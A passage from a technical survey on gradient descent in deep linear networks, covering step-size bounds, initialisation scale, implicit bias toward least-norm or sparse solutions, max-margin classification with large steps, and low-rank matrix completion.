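for every layer. They also bound the Hessian along each step, which lets them compare the second-order term with the actual squared gradient instead of its smallest possible value. For an exactly balanced start, their condition on the step size is

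η ≤ 2δ / (4ℓ₀ + δB),

where ℓ₀ is the initial loss and B is a bound on the Hessian's spectral norm that holds while the imbalance is at most δ. The value of δ is free. A small δ leaves little room for drift, while a large one raises B.

For the three-layer example, δ ≈ 0.027 is close to the best choice. It gives B ≈ 56 and a step size of about 0.027, which is 45,000 times what the theorem of Arora and colleagues allows.

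| Condition in the three-layer example | Step size |
|---|---|
| Ceiling, 2/sharpness at the flattest minima | 0.67 |
| 2/K for exactly balanced layers | 0.32 |
| Nguegnang and colleagues | 0.027 |
| Arora and colleagues, falling loss only | 7.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Arora and colleagues, full theorem | 6.0×10⁻⁷ |

As the depth L grows, the step size that Nguegnang and colleagues allow shrinks roughly as 1/L³, while the upper limit for a target of norm 1 shrinks as 1/L.

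Their theorem requires no margin, but it gives no rate and guarantees only that the weights converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. With two layers, that point is a global minimum for almost every start, provided the step size is constant or decreases to zero slowly enough. With three or more layers, they prove only that the final W is the best among matrices of its own rank, and they cannot say in advance what that rank will be. The deeper case is harder because saddle points become flatter with depth. At zero weights, a two-layer network has a direction of negative curvature (unless Φ = 0), along which gradient descent can escape. With three or more layers, the whole Hessian is zero there, so general theorems about avoiding saddles do not apply.

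Nguegnang and colleagues prove that the loss never rises at their step sizes. Arora and colleagues note that if the start has a margin, every critical point with a loss no higher than the initial loss is a global minimum. Together, these results imply that gradient descent with η = 0.027 converges to a global minimum in the three-layer example.

### Local constants and growing steps in two-layer networks

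Xu and colleagues avoid the worst case by letting the constants change during training. Their theorem covers two-layer networks and any smooth, strongly convex loss of the end-to-end matrix. For the half-squared loss, the PL constant at the current weights is

μ_t = σ_min(W_1)² + σ_min(W_2)²,

and the smoothness constant along the next step is

K_t = ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² + ‖W − Φ‖_F,

plus terms that vanish as the step size goes to zero. As the loss falls, K_t approaches ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖², the exact sharpness of a two-layer minimum.

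A step of 1/K_t multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ_t/K_t. For balanced layers near the solution for Φ = diag(4, ¼), the ratio μ_t/K_t is (¼ + ¼)/(4 + 4) = 1/16, so the bound is 0.94. At η = 1/8, each update multiplies the slower entry's error by 15/16, and the loss depends on the square of the error, so the true factor is about 0.88. The rates in earlier analyses, including that of Arora and colleagues, depend on the square of such a ratio, which would be 1/256 here.

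Because K_t tends to fall during training, the best step size tends to rise. Xu and colleagues prove exponential convergence, from a small enough initial step size η₀, for any schedule that never drops below η₀ and satisfies

η_t ≤ min{ (1 + η₀²)^(t/2)·η₀ , 1/K_t }.

The first limit allows the step size to grow exponentially while still controlling the drift in the layers' imbalance, but the growth can be slow. From η₀ = 0.01, a tenfold increase takes about 46,000 updates. In tests on networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and between 500 and 4,000 hidden units, the theoretical bound followed the measured loss closely. The schedule converged faster than both an earlier schedule from the same authors and backtracking line search, which tries several step sizes at each update.

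The theorem also replaces the margin with a weaker condition, which imbalance can satisfy. Let D = W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ, which gradient flow conserves. Since W_2ᵀW_2 = D + W_1W_1ᵀ, each eigenvalue of W_2ᵀW_2 is at least as large as the corresponding eigenvalue of D. If D has as many positive eigenvalues as the network has outputs, the singular values of W_2 cannot reach zero, even if W becomes rank-deficient. The negative eigenvalues of D can keep the singular values of W_1 above zero in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove that random weights from any continuous distribution almost surely satisfy their condition when the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs and outputs combined.

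Very wide layers can converge almost as fast as a single matrix, because suitably scaled random weights give each layer nearly equal singular values. But the minima near such a starting point can be sharp. With ten inputs, ten outputs, 1,000 hidden units and standard Gaussian weights, each layer has a squared spectral norm of about 1,200. These sum to about 2,400, so a nearby minimum is stable only for step sizes below about 0.0008. Smaller initial weights lead to flatter minima, but they also shrink D and weaken its protection against vanishing gradients.

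### Layers that start too small

Because each layer's gradient contains the product of the others, it cannot exceed s^(L−1)‖W − Φ‖_F if every layer has spectral norm at most s. For L equal scalar weights and a target of 1, gradient flow gives

ds/dt = s^(L−1)(1 − s^L).

While s is small, the last factor is close to 1. The time s takes to grow from s₀ to about 1 is roughly ln(1/s₀) with two layers and s₀^(−(L−2))/(L−2) with L > 2 layers. For s₀ = 0.1, the time is about 2.3 with two layers, 10 with three, 330 with five and 12.5 million with ten.

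This can happen even when the individual weights are not small. Shamir considers scalar layers drawn independently with mean zero and variance 1, the one-dimensional version of the common Xavier initialisation. If the weights are Gaussian, each has an average size of about 0.8, and the product of 49 of them has an average size of about 2×10⁻⁵. A few unusually large products dominate that average, and a typical product is nearer 3×10⁻¹⁴. For a target such as −1, Shamir proves that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with depth, except with an exponentially small probability.

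The theorem holds even for large steps, up to a bound that grows exponentially with L. The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient is exponentially small throughout a region around the starting point, so a run needs exponentially many updates to leave it. The estimate is nearly tight, because a matching result shows that with small enough steps and mild conditions on the starting point, a number of updates exponential in L, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, is also sufficient.

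Matrix layers can have the same problem. In Shamir's experiments with the target −I, the number of updates also appeared to grow exponentially with depth when the layers started from Xavier weights. In additional experiments with other objectives, exponential times were not particularly common.

Arora and colleagues found that depth also narrows the range of usable starting weights. They trained networks on a gas-sensor dataset with 128 inputs and one output, starting from independent Gaussian weights and using the best step size for each initial scale. A three-layer network reached the target accuracy within a few hundred updates over a range of initial scales. An eight-layer network converged in reasonable time only within a narrow range, and some settings outside that range had not converged after a million updates. Small weights make the layers nearly balanced but the product tiny, while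 large weights reduce both the balance and the margin.

Their remedy, balanced initialisation, is to choose the product first. It draws a random end-to-end matrix, takes its singular value decomposition and gives every layer the L-th roots of its singular values. If the product has norm 0.01, each of eight layers has norm 0.56, so the product can start small without the layers being tiny. Both networks converged quickly at nearly every scale tested with this method. It also made training faster and more reliable across initial scales for a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits with random batches and a different loss, a case the theory does not cover.

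### Which minimum a small start reaches

Networks that start from small weights are slow to move away from zero but end close to the flattest minima. Marion and Chizat prove this for gradient flow in networks with a single output. Their theorem requires that the initial loss be no higher than the loss with all weights at zero, and that the initial gradient be nonzero. Setting one layer to zero and the others to small Gaussian weights satisfies both conditions. The theorem doesn't require exact balance or a margin.

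The single output forces the layers towards rank one. The last layer W_L is a row vector, so W_LᵀW_L has rank one. Gradient flow conserves the difference between W_LᵀW_L and W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ, which is tiny at the start. As the weights grow, W_{L−1} must therefore approach a rank-one matrix whose left singular vector is aligned with W_L. The same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

Marion and Chizat make this precise with a single number ε, which combines the largest squared Frobenius norm of any layer at the start with the initial imbalances. Throughout training,

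- the squares of all the singular values of a layer except the largest add up to at most ε,
- the squared spectral norms of any two layers differ by at most ε,
- the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers are aligned, up to an error of ε divided by the squared spectral norm.

These facts also imply that the loss converges. The gradient for the first layer is large unless the product of the later layers, W_L…W_2, is small. If the first layer has a large norm, so do all the others, and because they are aligned, their product is large too. If the first layer has a small norm, W_L…W_2 must be large, because the loss has already fallen below its value at W = 0, so W cannot be close to zero. In both cases the PL condition holds after a short initial period, so the loss converges exponentially fast. The theorem states only that the PL constant is positive, so convergence times could still be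 exponential in depth.

Let w* be the coefficient vector that minimises the loss, and suppose that its norm is at least 1, the data covariance has full rank and 32L√ε is at most 1. Marion and Chizat prove that the spectral norm of every layer then ends between (‖w*‖/2)^(1/L) and (2‖w*‖)^(1/L). With ten layers, each norm is within about 7 per cent of ‖w*‖^(1/L), the norm of balanced layers. The final sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ₀ times the minimum, where Λ and λ₀ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance. For whitened data, this factor is 4, whatever the width or depth.

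The condition on ε is very strict in deep networks. With ten layers, every layer must start with a Frobenius norm below about 0.0018. For whitened data and ‖w*‖ = 1, the bound on the gradient implies that gradient flow takes at least 10²¹ units of time for any layer to reach a norm near 1. At the largest stable step size, 0.2, that corresponds to about 5×10²¹ updates of gradient descent. With three layers, the corresponding time is about 165 units. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary, because in the experiments by Marion and Chizat described earlier, training from small weights finished and ended near the minimum sharpness.

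This bias towards flat minima implicitly regularises the weights but not the learned function, because the covariance has full rank and so every global minimum gives the same predictions. The low rank of the layers does not make the function simpler either, since any non-zero linear map with a single output has rank one. Small initialisation affects only how the norm of w* is divided among the layers, and therefore which step sizes are stable at the end of training.

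## Regression and classification with more parameters than data

With fewer examples than input variables, infinitely many linear maps fit the data exactly, so the starting weights affect the predictions on new inputs as well as how the map is factored across the layers. These effects depend on how the layers are connected and whether the loss has a minimum.

### The fit of least Euclidean norm

Take a single layer with one output, so that the prediction for an input x is wᵀx. There are m examples with linearly independent inputs x_1, …, x_m in d dimensions, and m is less than d. If r_i = wᵀx_i − y_i is the error on example i, the gradient of the half-squared loss, averaged over the examples, is

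(r_1x_1 + … + r_mx_m)/m.

Every update therefore adds a linear combination of the inputs to w. If w starts at zero, it stays in the span of the inputs. The loss curves upwards in every direction within that span, so if the step size η is below 2/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, gradient descent converges to a w in the span that fits the data exactly.

Let w′ be any other exact fit. The difference w′ − w gives zero on every training input, so it is perpendicular to the span of the inputs and therefore to w. By Pythagoras' theorem,

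‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w′ − w‖²,

so w is the exact fit of least Euclidean norm. From a different start, the part of w perpendicular to the inputs never changes, and gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to the start.

For example, the single equation w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 has one input, (1, 2), and the target 5. If gradient descent starts from zero, w is always a multiple c·(1, 2), and each update with step size η multiplies c − 1 by 1 − 5η. It converges to (1, 2) if η is below 0.4, and the step size does not affect which solution it finds. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 2.5), with a sum of 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). If gradient descent starts from (3, 0), it converges to (3.4, 0.8).

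With several outputs, the same argument applies to each row of W, the fit that gradient descent finds from zero. Let P be the projection onto the span of the inputs. Every exact fit W′ satisfies W′P = W. Multiplying by a projection cannot increase any singular value, so W has the smallest spectral norm, Frobenius norm, nuclear norm and Schatten quasi-norms of any exact fit. These norms can have different minimisers when the data are individual entries of a matrix, as in the earlier example with a missing entry.

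### Fully connected layers

Adding fully connected layers does not change this solution if the starting weights are small enough. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) prove this in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*. As they scale a fixed set of starting weights towards zero, the coefficients that gradient flow learns tend to the exact fit of least Euclidean norm at any depth, as long as the loss converges to zero.

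The reason is similar to the one-layer case. Each row of the first layer's gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so if z is perpendicular to all of them, training never changes W_1z. The trained network's output on z is therefore W_L…W_2 applied to the initial value of W_1z. As the initial weights shrink, that value tends to zero while the later layers stay bounded, so the output tends to zero too.

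A small start is not always necessary. Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, set the last layer to zero and give the first layer orthogonal columns of length c. Gradient flow then reaches the least-norm fit for every c. Only the layers depend on c. If the fit has a single output and norm s, the top singular values of the two layers at the end satisfy

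‖W_1‖² = √(s² + c⁴/4) + c²/2 and ‖W_2‖² = √(s² + c⁴/4) − c²/2,

and the other singular values of W_1 are still c. The table applies these formulas to w_1 + 2w_2 = 5, where s = √5. With one example, the sharpness of a two-layer minimum is ‖W_1x‖² + ‖x‖²‖W_2‖², which gives the last column.

| Start c | Singular values of W_1 at the end | ‖W_2‖ at the end | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.50 and 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.089 |
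| 1 | 1.67 and 1 | 1.34 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 4.04 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.024 |

All three networks compute the same map. With a small initialisation, the first layer ends up almost rank one and responds almost only to the direction that matters for the prediction, whereas with a large one it still responds almost equally to all directions. Varre and colleagues observed the same pattern with five examples, ten inputs, three outputs and 200 hidden units. At c ≈ 0.014 only three singular values of the first layer were large, and at c ≈ 1.4 all ten were. Training that produces low rank is slower, because their bound on the loss after time t is proportional to 1/(c²t).

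A larger step size would not lead a two-layer network to the least-norm fit. In this example, the lowest possible sharpness is 10√5 ≈ 22.4, and every exact fit has a factorisation that attains it. The largest stable step size falls from 0.4 with one layer to 0.089 with two. Because this limit is the same for (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0), only the initial weights favour (1, 2).

### Diagonal networks

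In a diagonal network, each input has its own chain of scalar weights, so no layer mixes the inputs. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version in which the coefficient of input i is a difference of two products,

β_i = a_i^L − b_i^L,

with all the a_i and b_i starting at α. The second product allows negative coefficients and makes every coefficient zero at the start.

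For two layers and one example, gradient flow changes a_i at a rate proportional to x_ia_i, and b_i at the opposite rate. At any time, a_i is therefore α·e^(x_iτ/2) and b_i is α·e^(−x_iτ/2), for a number τ that is the same for all the inputs. For the equation w_1 + 2w_2 = 5, this gives

β_1 = 2α² sinh τ and β_2 = 2α² sinh 2τ.

If α is large, a small τ is enough to fit the target. The hyperbolic sine is almost linear near zero, so β_2 is about twice β_1 and the solution is close to (1, 2). If α is small, τ has to be large. In that range β_2 grows exponentially faster than β_1 and accounts for nearly all of the target.

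| Start α | Solution | Sum of absolute values | Largest stable η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | 3.00 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | 2.96 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.422) | 2.58 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | 2.51 | 0.050 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove a general version for any number of examples. If gradient flow on the two-layer network reaches an exact fit, it is the one that minimises the sum of α²q(β_i/α²), where

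q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large start favours a small Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln|z|. The logarithm varies so slowly that, as α shrinks, the sum of the q terms becomes nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values. The large-start limit is often called the kernel or lazy regime, because the network behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights. The small-start limit is called the rich regime.

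A moderately large α gives a solution close to the Euclidean one, but Woodworth and colleagues show that some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the absolute-value solution. This happens when two inputs are almost equally useful. If the input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the absolute-value solution still uses only the second coefficient, but α must be about 2×10⁻¹¹ for the first coefficient to fall to 1 per cent of the second.

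With three or more layers, the limits are the same but α can be much larger, because it only needs to be polynomially small. For the input (1, 1.1), three layers need an α of about 0.04. The small-start limit is the absolute-value solution at every depth, whereas the effect of an explicit penalty depends on depth. Penalising the squared weights of an L-layer diagonal network amounts to penalising the sum of |β_i|^(2/L), which favours sparse solutions more strongly as L grows.

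In these networks the flattest minimum can be far from the solution that gradient descent reaches from a small start. For a two-layer network and a single example, the least sharpness of a solution β is 4Σx_i²|β_i|, which is 40 for (0, 2.5), 36 for (1, 2) and 20 for (5, 0). The flattest of these, (5, 0), puts all the weight on the input that has zero weight in the absolute-value solution, (0, 2.5). At step sizes between 0.05 and 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at (0, 2.5), but (5, 0) is stable.

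Yun and colleagues compared three two-layer architectures on the same equation with a target of 1 instead of 5. They started all three at the same linear coefficients and used a step size of 0.001. From small weights, the fully connected network ended near (0.2, 0.4) and the diagonal one near (0, 0.5). A convolutional network, whose layers slide a filter around the input, ended near (0.33, 0.33). As its starting weights approach zero, its solution approaches the one whose Fourier transform has the smallest sum of absolute values. With two inputs, that solution makes the larger coefficient as small as possible.

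### When a small norm predicts well

The equation w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 does not determine which of these solutions is right. If the true coefficients are (1, 2), the diagonal network's answer (0, 2.5) gives wrong predictions for every input except multiples of (1, 2). If they are (0, 2.5), the fully connected network's answer is wrong for those same inputs. Choosing a solution with a small norm helps only if the true coefficients are also small in that norm, relative to the other exact fits.

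When the norm is Euclidean and the labels have no noise, the least-norm fit is the projection of the true coefficients onto the span of the training inputs. It therefore predicts well if new inputs lie close to that span. If all the inputs come from a 20-dimensional subspace, 20 independent examples are enough, however large d is. If the inputs are Gaussian and spread equally over all d dimensions, the average squared error after m examples is still 1 − m/d times the error of always predicting zero.

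The choice of norm can matter a great deal on sparse problems. Woodworth and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only k of the d inputs. To predict well, the absolute-value solution needs on the order of k ln d examples, while the Euclidean one needs on the order of d. With k = 5 and d = 1,000, k ln d is about 35, though the requirement also includes a constant factor. At 100 examples, the Euclidean solution would still have about 90 per cent of the initial error. A diagonal network needs small initial weights to predict well on such a problem, but training takes longer as they get smaller because zero weights are a saddle point. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest initial weights that still lead to good predictions.

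A solution's norm is a less reliable guide to its quality than it may seem. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, study the exact fit with the smallest p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers of the absolute values), where 1 < p ≤ 2. They measure how its r-norm grows with the amount of data, for various r up to p.

Suppose only one of the d true coefficients is non-zero. With few examples, most of the solution's norm comes from small, spurious coefficients, and every r-norm grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples m. The true coefficient starts to dominate when m reaches about d^(2−2/p), ignoring constants. After that, r-norms with r above 2(p − 1) level off, while those with smaller r grow as m^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))). For p = 1.9, for example, the 1-norm grows as m^0.44, but the 1.9-norm levels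 off.

In Zhang and Louis's experiments with d = 50,000 and p = 1.5, the change came at about 1,400 examples, close to the predicted value. With 50 equal non-zero coefficients, it came later. For p = 1.9, the predicted change is at about 28,000 examples, which their experiments did not reach. They also trained diagonal networks, matched each starting scale α to an effective p, and found the same pattern. Whether more data appears to make the solution more complex can therefore depend on which norm of the trained network is measured.

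### Separable classification has no finite minimum

In classification with labels y_i of +1 or −1, the usual loss is the logistic loss, the average of ln(1 + e^(−y_iwᵀx_i)). The data are linearly separable if some w gives y_iwᵀx_i > 0 for every example. Doubling such a w makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as w grows without bound in every norm. A small norm can therefore only help describe the direction of w, not w itself.

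That direction is the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector w with the largest margin, where the margin is the smallest value of y_iwᵀx_i. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest w for which every y_iwᵀx_i is at least 1. Yun and colleagues recount the theorem of Soudry and co-authors (2018) that gradient descent on a single layer converges to this direction. Late in training, the gradient weights each example by roughly e^(−y_iwᵀx_i), so the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, determine almost all further growth of w.

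For instance, take the input (1, 2) with label +1 and the input (0, −3) with label −1. The shortest w for which the label times w·x is at least 1 on both inputs is (0.2, 0.4), which points in the same direction as the least-norm regression solution.

Convergence to this direction is slow. When a single layer is trained on only the first example, gradient flow makes w approximately (1, 2)·ln(5t)/5 after a long time t. The length of w is only 3.8 at t = 1,000, so initial weights of ordinary size still affect its direction. Yun and colleagues trained two-layer networks on both examples for two million updates at a step size of 0.0005, which also corresponds to t = 1,000. The loss fell to about 10⁻⁵ or less, but the direction still depended noticeably on the initial weights.

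Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, extend the result to any depth. They assume that the initial gradient is not zero and that the initial loss is no higher than the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Gradient flow then brings the loss to zero, and

- the norm of every layer grows without bound,
- every layer approaches a rank-one matrix, relative to its size,
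- the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers align.

For almost all data whose support vectors span the input space, the end-to-end map also converges to the maximum-margin direction.

As in Marion and Chizat's proof for regression, the conserved differences between layers keep ‖W_i‖_F² − ‖W_i‖², the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the largest, below a constant D that depends only on the starting weights. In regression the layers stop growing, so D has to be small for them to end close to rank one. In separable classification ‖W_i‖ grows without bound, so D eventually becomes negligible by comparison. The starting weights therefore don't need to be small, but alignment may take a long time if they aren't.

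Depth affects diagonal networks differently in classification than in regression. Yun and colleagues prove that, if the loss goes to zero and the gradient settles into a fixed direction, an L-layer diagonal classifier converges in direction to a stationary point of the margin problem that minimises the sum of |β_i|^(2/L). An explicit penalty on the weights would give the same quantity. In regression, training from a small initialisation minimises the sum of |β_i| at every depth.

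### Why a fixed ceiling on the step size fails

In regression, the step size η must be at most 2 divided by the sharpness at some minimum. Separable classification has no minimum at which to evaluate this limit. For a single layer and inputs of length at most 1, the sharpness of the logistic loss is never greater than the loss. So for any η, the sharpness falls below 2/η once the loss is small enough, and the curvature then no longer destabilises training.

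In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent from zero weights reaches such a low loss for every constant η, however large. The loss may oscillate at first, but it falls to 1/η or less within a number of updates of order max(η, m)/γ², where γ is the maximum margin. From then on it falls at every update, and after t more updates it is about 1/(γ²ηt), up to logarithmic factors.

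Each update adds a term η²‖∇ℓ‖² to the squared distance from a target point, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and this term is the usual obstacle to large steps. The proof uses a target point far along the maximum-margin direction, at a distance that grows with η. Every example moves w in that direction by at least γ times its weight in the gradient, and this progress outweighs the extra term.

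Larger steps thus lengthen the first phase but speed up the second. For a fixed budget of T updates, Wu and colleagues balance the two with η = γ²T/120, which gives a final loss of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. With T = 100,000 and γ = 0.5, this η is about 208, while the standard guarantee that the loss keeps falling covers step sizes only up to 8. Wu and colleagues also construct a two-example dataset on which the loss can fall no faster than 1/T if it never rises.

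The oscillating phase is usually much shorter than that bound suggests. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, prove that, for a fixed number of examples and a small enough fixed margin, its worst-case length grows only as

(ln η)^min(m−2, d−2).

This disproves a conjecture that, in every dimension, the length has a bound independent of η, but it still permits far larger steps. With three examples in three dimensions, η can grow exponentially with T, and the final loss then shrinks exponentially too. The constants depend on the number of examples and the margin, so the practical gain on a large dataset is unclear.

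A low loss does not mean that w is close to the maximum-margin direction. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) recounts a theorem that every constant step size eventually leads to that direction. But if η grows with T, Wu and colleagues' bound on the length of w also grows with η, and they cannot guarantee a good margin at the end of the run.

Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) use the loss e^(−x)y² in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* to explain what can go wrong with large steps. The variable x stands for progress along the maximum-margin direction and y for the deviation from it. Each update multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x) and adds ηe^(−x)y² to x. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0.1 with η = 10, the first update takes y to −1.9 and the loss from 0.01 to 3.3. The second takes x to 32.8 and y to 32.5, and the loss drops to 6×10⁻¹². The large deviation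 stabilised training by pushing x into a flat region, but the region is so flat that y then hardly changes. In logistic regression x continues to grow, so the deviation eventually becomes negligible relative to x. However, Tarmoun and colleagues show that the deviation can remain large after any given number of updates.

If the data are not separable, the logistic loss usually has a finite minimum, and the 2/sharpness limit applies again. Gradient descent with large steps may then cycle instead of converging.

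In deep linear networks, growing layers raise the curvature while the falling loss lowers it. Ji and Telgarsky's bound accounts only for the growing layers. If every layer has Frobenius norm at most R, with R at least 1, their smoothness constant for the logistic loss is 2.5·L²R^(2L−2), and their proof for gradient descent uses smaller steps as R grows. Their step-size rule also requires R to exceed every layer's norm by at least 1. For three scalar layers, all equal to 2, and a single example with input 1 and label +1, R must be at least 3, so the constant is at least about 1,820 and the step size is at most about 1/1,820. The actual sharpness there is about 0.015, because the network already classifies the example with a margin of 8, so the 2/sharpness threshold is about 136. The shrinking steps are therefore needed for the proof rather than for training late in a run, but Ji and Telgarsky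 leave open whether gradient descent converges with constant steps.

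## Completing a matrix from some of its entries

In regression with a single output, a fully connected network that starts near zero learns the same map at any depth. Depth matters much more in matrix completion, where the task is to predict the unknown entries of a matrix from the known ones. The matrix might be a table of film ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most entries missing.

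The training loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the observed entries. A one-layer network that starts at zero leaves the missing entries at zero because the loss does not depend on them. With two or more layers, each weight affects at least a whole row or column of the product, so fitting the observed entries also changes the missing ones.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Candès and Recht showed in 2009 that, under some technical conditions, a low-rank matrix can be recovered exactly from enough of its entries by choosing the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues found in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent on two factors can also recover such matrices, even when nothing in the model or the loss limits the rank. They conjectured that, with small enough steps and a starting point close enough to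 zero, gradient descent converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

They state the conjecture for positive semidefinite matrices W = UUᵀ and for general linear measurements, each of which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of W and a known symmetric matrix A. With a single measurement, gradient flow from W(0) gives

W(t) = e^(sA) W(0) e^(sA),

where the number s accumulates the error over time. If W(0) = αI and α is tiny, s has to become large before W fits the measurement, and the top eigenvector of A then dominates W. That is also the cheapest direction in nuclear norm, since a unit of nuclear norm there changes the measurement the most.

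Gunasekar and colleagues prove the conjecture for starts at αI when all the measurement matrices commute, provided the limit exists and fits the data. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to a diagonal network, which minimises the sum of absolute values from a small start. This condition is very restrictive in completion, because the measurement matrices for two entries of a symmetric matrix commute only if the entries share no index.

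In another of their experiments, with a 50×50 matrix of rank two and 300 random measurements, gradient descent from a very small start reached a solution with almost exactly the least nuclear norm. They also ran a grid search over 3×3 symmetric completion problems, with four of the six distinct entries observed and ten possible values for each. Most solutions from small starts had nearly the least nuclear norm.

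Some of the larger completion tests showed a visible gap, which they attributed to the finite initialisation, numerical error or possibly a weakness in the conjecture. A gap also appeared on MovieLens 100K, which has about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
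| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Factorisation brought the nuclear norm close to its minimum, as the conjecture predicts. But the solution with the slightly larger norm made better predictions, which suggests that gradient descent may favour something other than a small nuclear norm.

### How depth separates the singular values

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, explain the tendency towards low rank by following each singular value during training. Under gradient flow with L balanced layers, the end-to-end matrix changes at the rate

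dW/dt = −Σ_i (WWᵀ)^((L−i)/L) G (WᵀW)^((i−1)/L),

where G contains the errors on the observed entries and zeros elsewhere. Let σ be a singular value of W with left and right singular vectors u and v. Its rate of change is uᵀ(dW/dt)v, because the turning of the unit vectors u and v does not affect σ to first order. In the i-th term, the power of WWᵀ contributes σ^(2(L−i)/L) and the power of WᵀW contributes σ^(2(i−1)/L). The product is σ^(2−2/L) in each of the L terms, so

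dσ/dt = L·σ^(2−2/L)·(−uᵀGv).

The last factor measures how fast the loss falls as σ grows, and for a given W it does not depend on depth. Depth enters through the factor L·σ^(2−2/L), which makes large singular values move faster than small ones. This factor is also the curvature of the fully observed loss in the direction uvᵀ, so a singular value that moves quickly also limits the step size.

The effect is easiest to see with a single measurement and singular vectors that no longer change. Suppose two singular values start equal, and the loss pulls one half as strongly as the other. The last two columns of the table give the size of the more weakly pulled value when the other reaches 1.

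| Depth L | Exponent 2 − 2/L | Factor at σ = 1 relative to σ = 0.01 | Weaker value, start 0.01 | Weaker value, start 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 | 0.045 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.0004 |
| Infinite limit | 2 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

With one layer, the weaker singular value ends up half as large as the stronger one. With two layers, shrinking the initialisation by a factor of 100 shrinks the weaker value by only a factor of 10. With three or more, the weaker value shrinks almost in proportion to the initialisation. Most of the benefit comes from adding the third layer, and further layers add little.

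Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they completed random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. All hidden layers had width 100, and both the step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights were 0.001. With many observed entries, networks of two, three and four layers all recovered the matrix, as did minimising the nuclear norm. With few observed entries, the networks had smaller errors than the least-nuclear-norm solution, and those with three or four layers did much better than those with two.

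In those harder cases, the networks reached a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. It is about 1.75 for singular values 3 and 1, and 2 for two equal ones. A smaller initialisation lowered the effective rank in two-layer networks but made no visible difference in three-layer ones.

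In two further runs, Arora and colleagues trained networks on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 MovieLens ratings. The singular values stayed near zero at first, then rose quickly, and the transition was sharper in deeper networks. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) also reports that networks with two or more layers and small initial weights can recover low-rank matrices without an explicit nuclear-norm penalty, while single-layer networks cannot.

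### Rank grows one step at a time

The singular-value equation describes the speed of growth but not where training ends. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, relate the end point to a procedure they call greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the top eigenvector of −G, the direction in which adding a small rank-one matrix lowers the loss fastest.
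3. Add a tiny component in that direction, and train with the rank limited to one more than before until the gradient vanishes.
4. Stop if the result minimises the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices. Otherwise return to step 2.

Gradient flow on W = UUᵀ from a tiny start follows the same path because G hardly changes while W is small, which makes the equation for U approximately linear. The component of U along the top eigenvector of −G then grows exponentially faster than the rest. For the fully observed target diag(3, 1) and W(0) = 10⁻⁶·I, the first entry rises to about 3 near time 2.3, and the second rises to about 1 near time 6.9. Between those times, W is very close to rank one.

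Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for the first phase if −G at zero has a unique, positive top eigenvalue. If the first phase ends at an exact fit, gradient flow converges to that fit as the initialisation shrinks. For later phases, they assume further technical conditions, which they expect to hold in general. They tested the whole path on a 20×20 matrix of rank three with 30 per cent of its entries observed, and gradient descent passed close to the points predicted by the greedy procedure.

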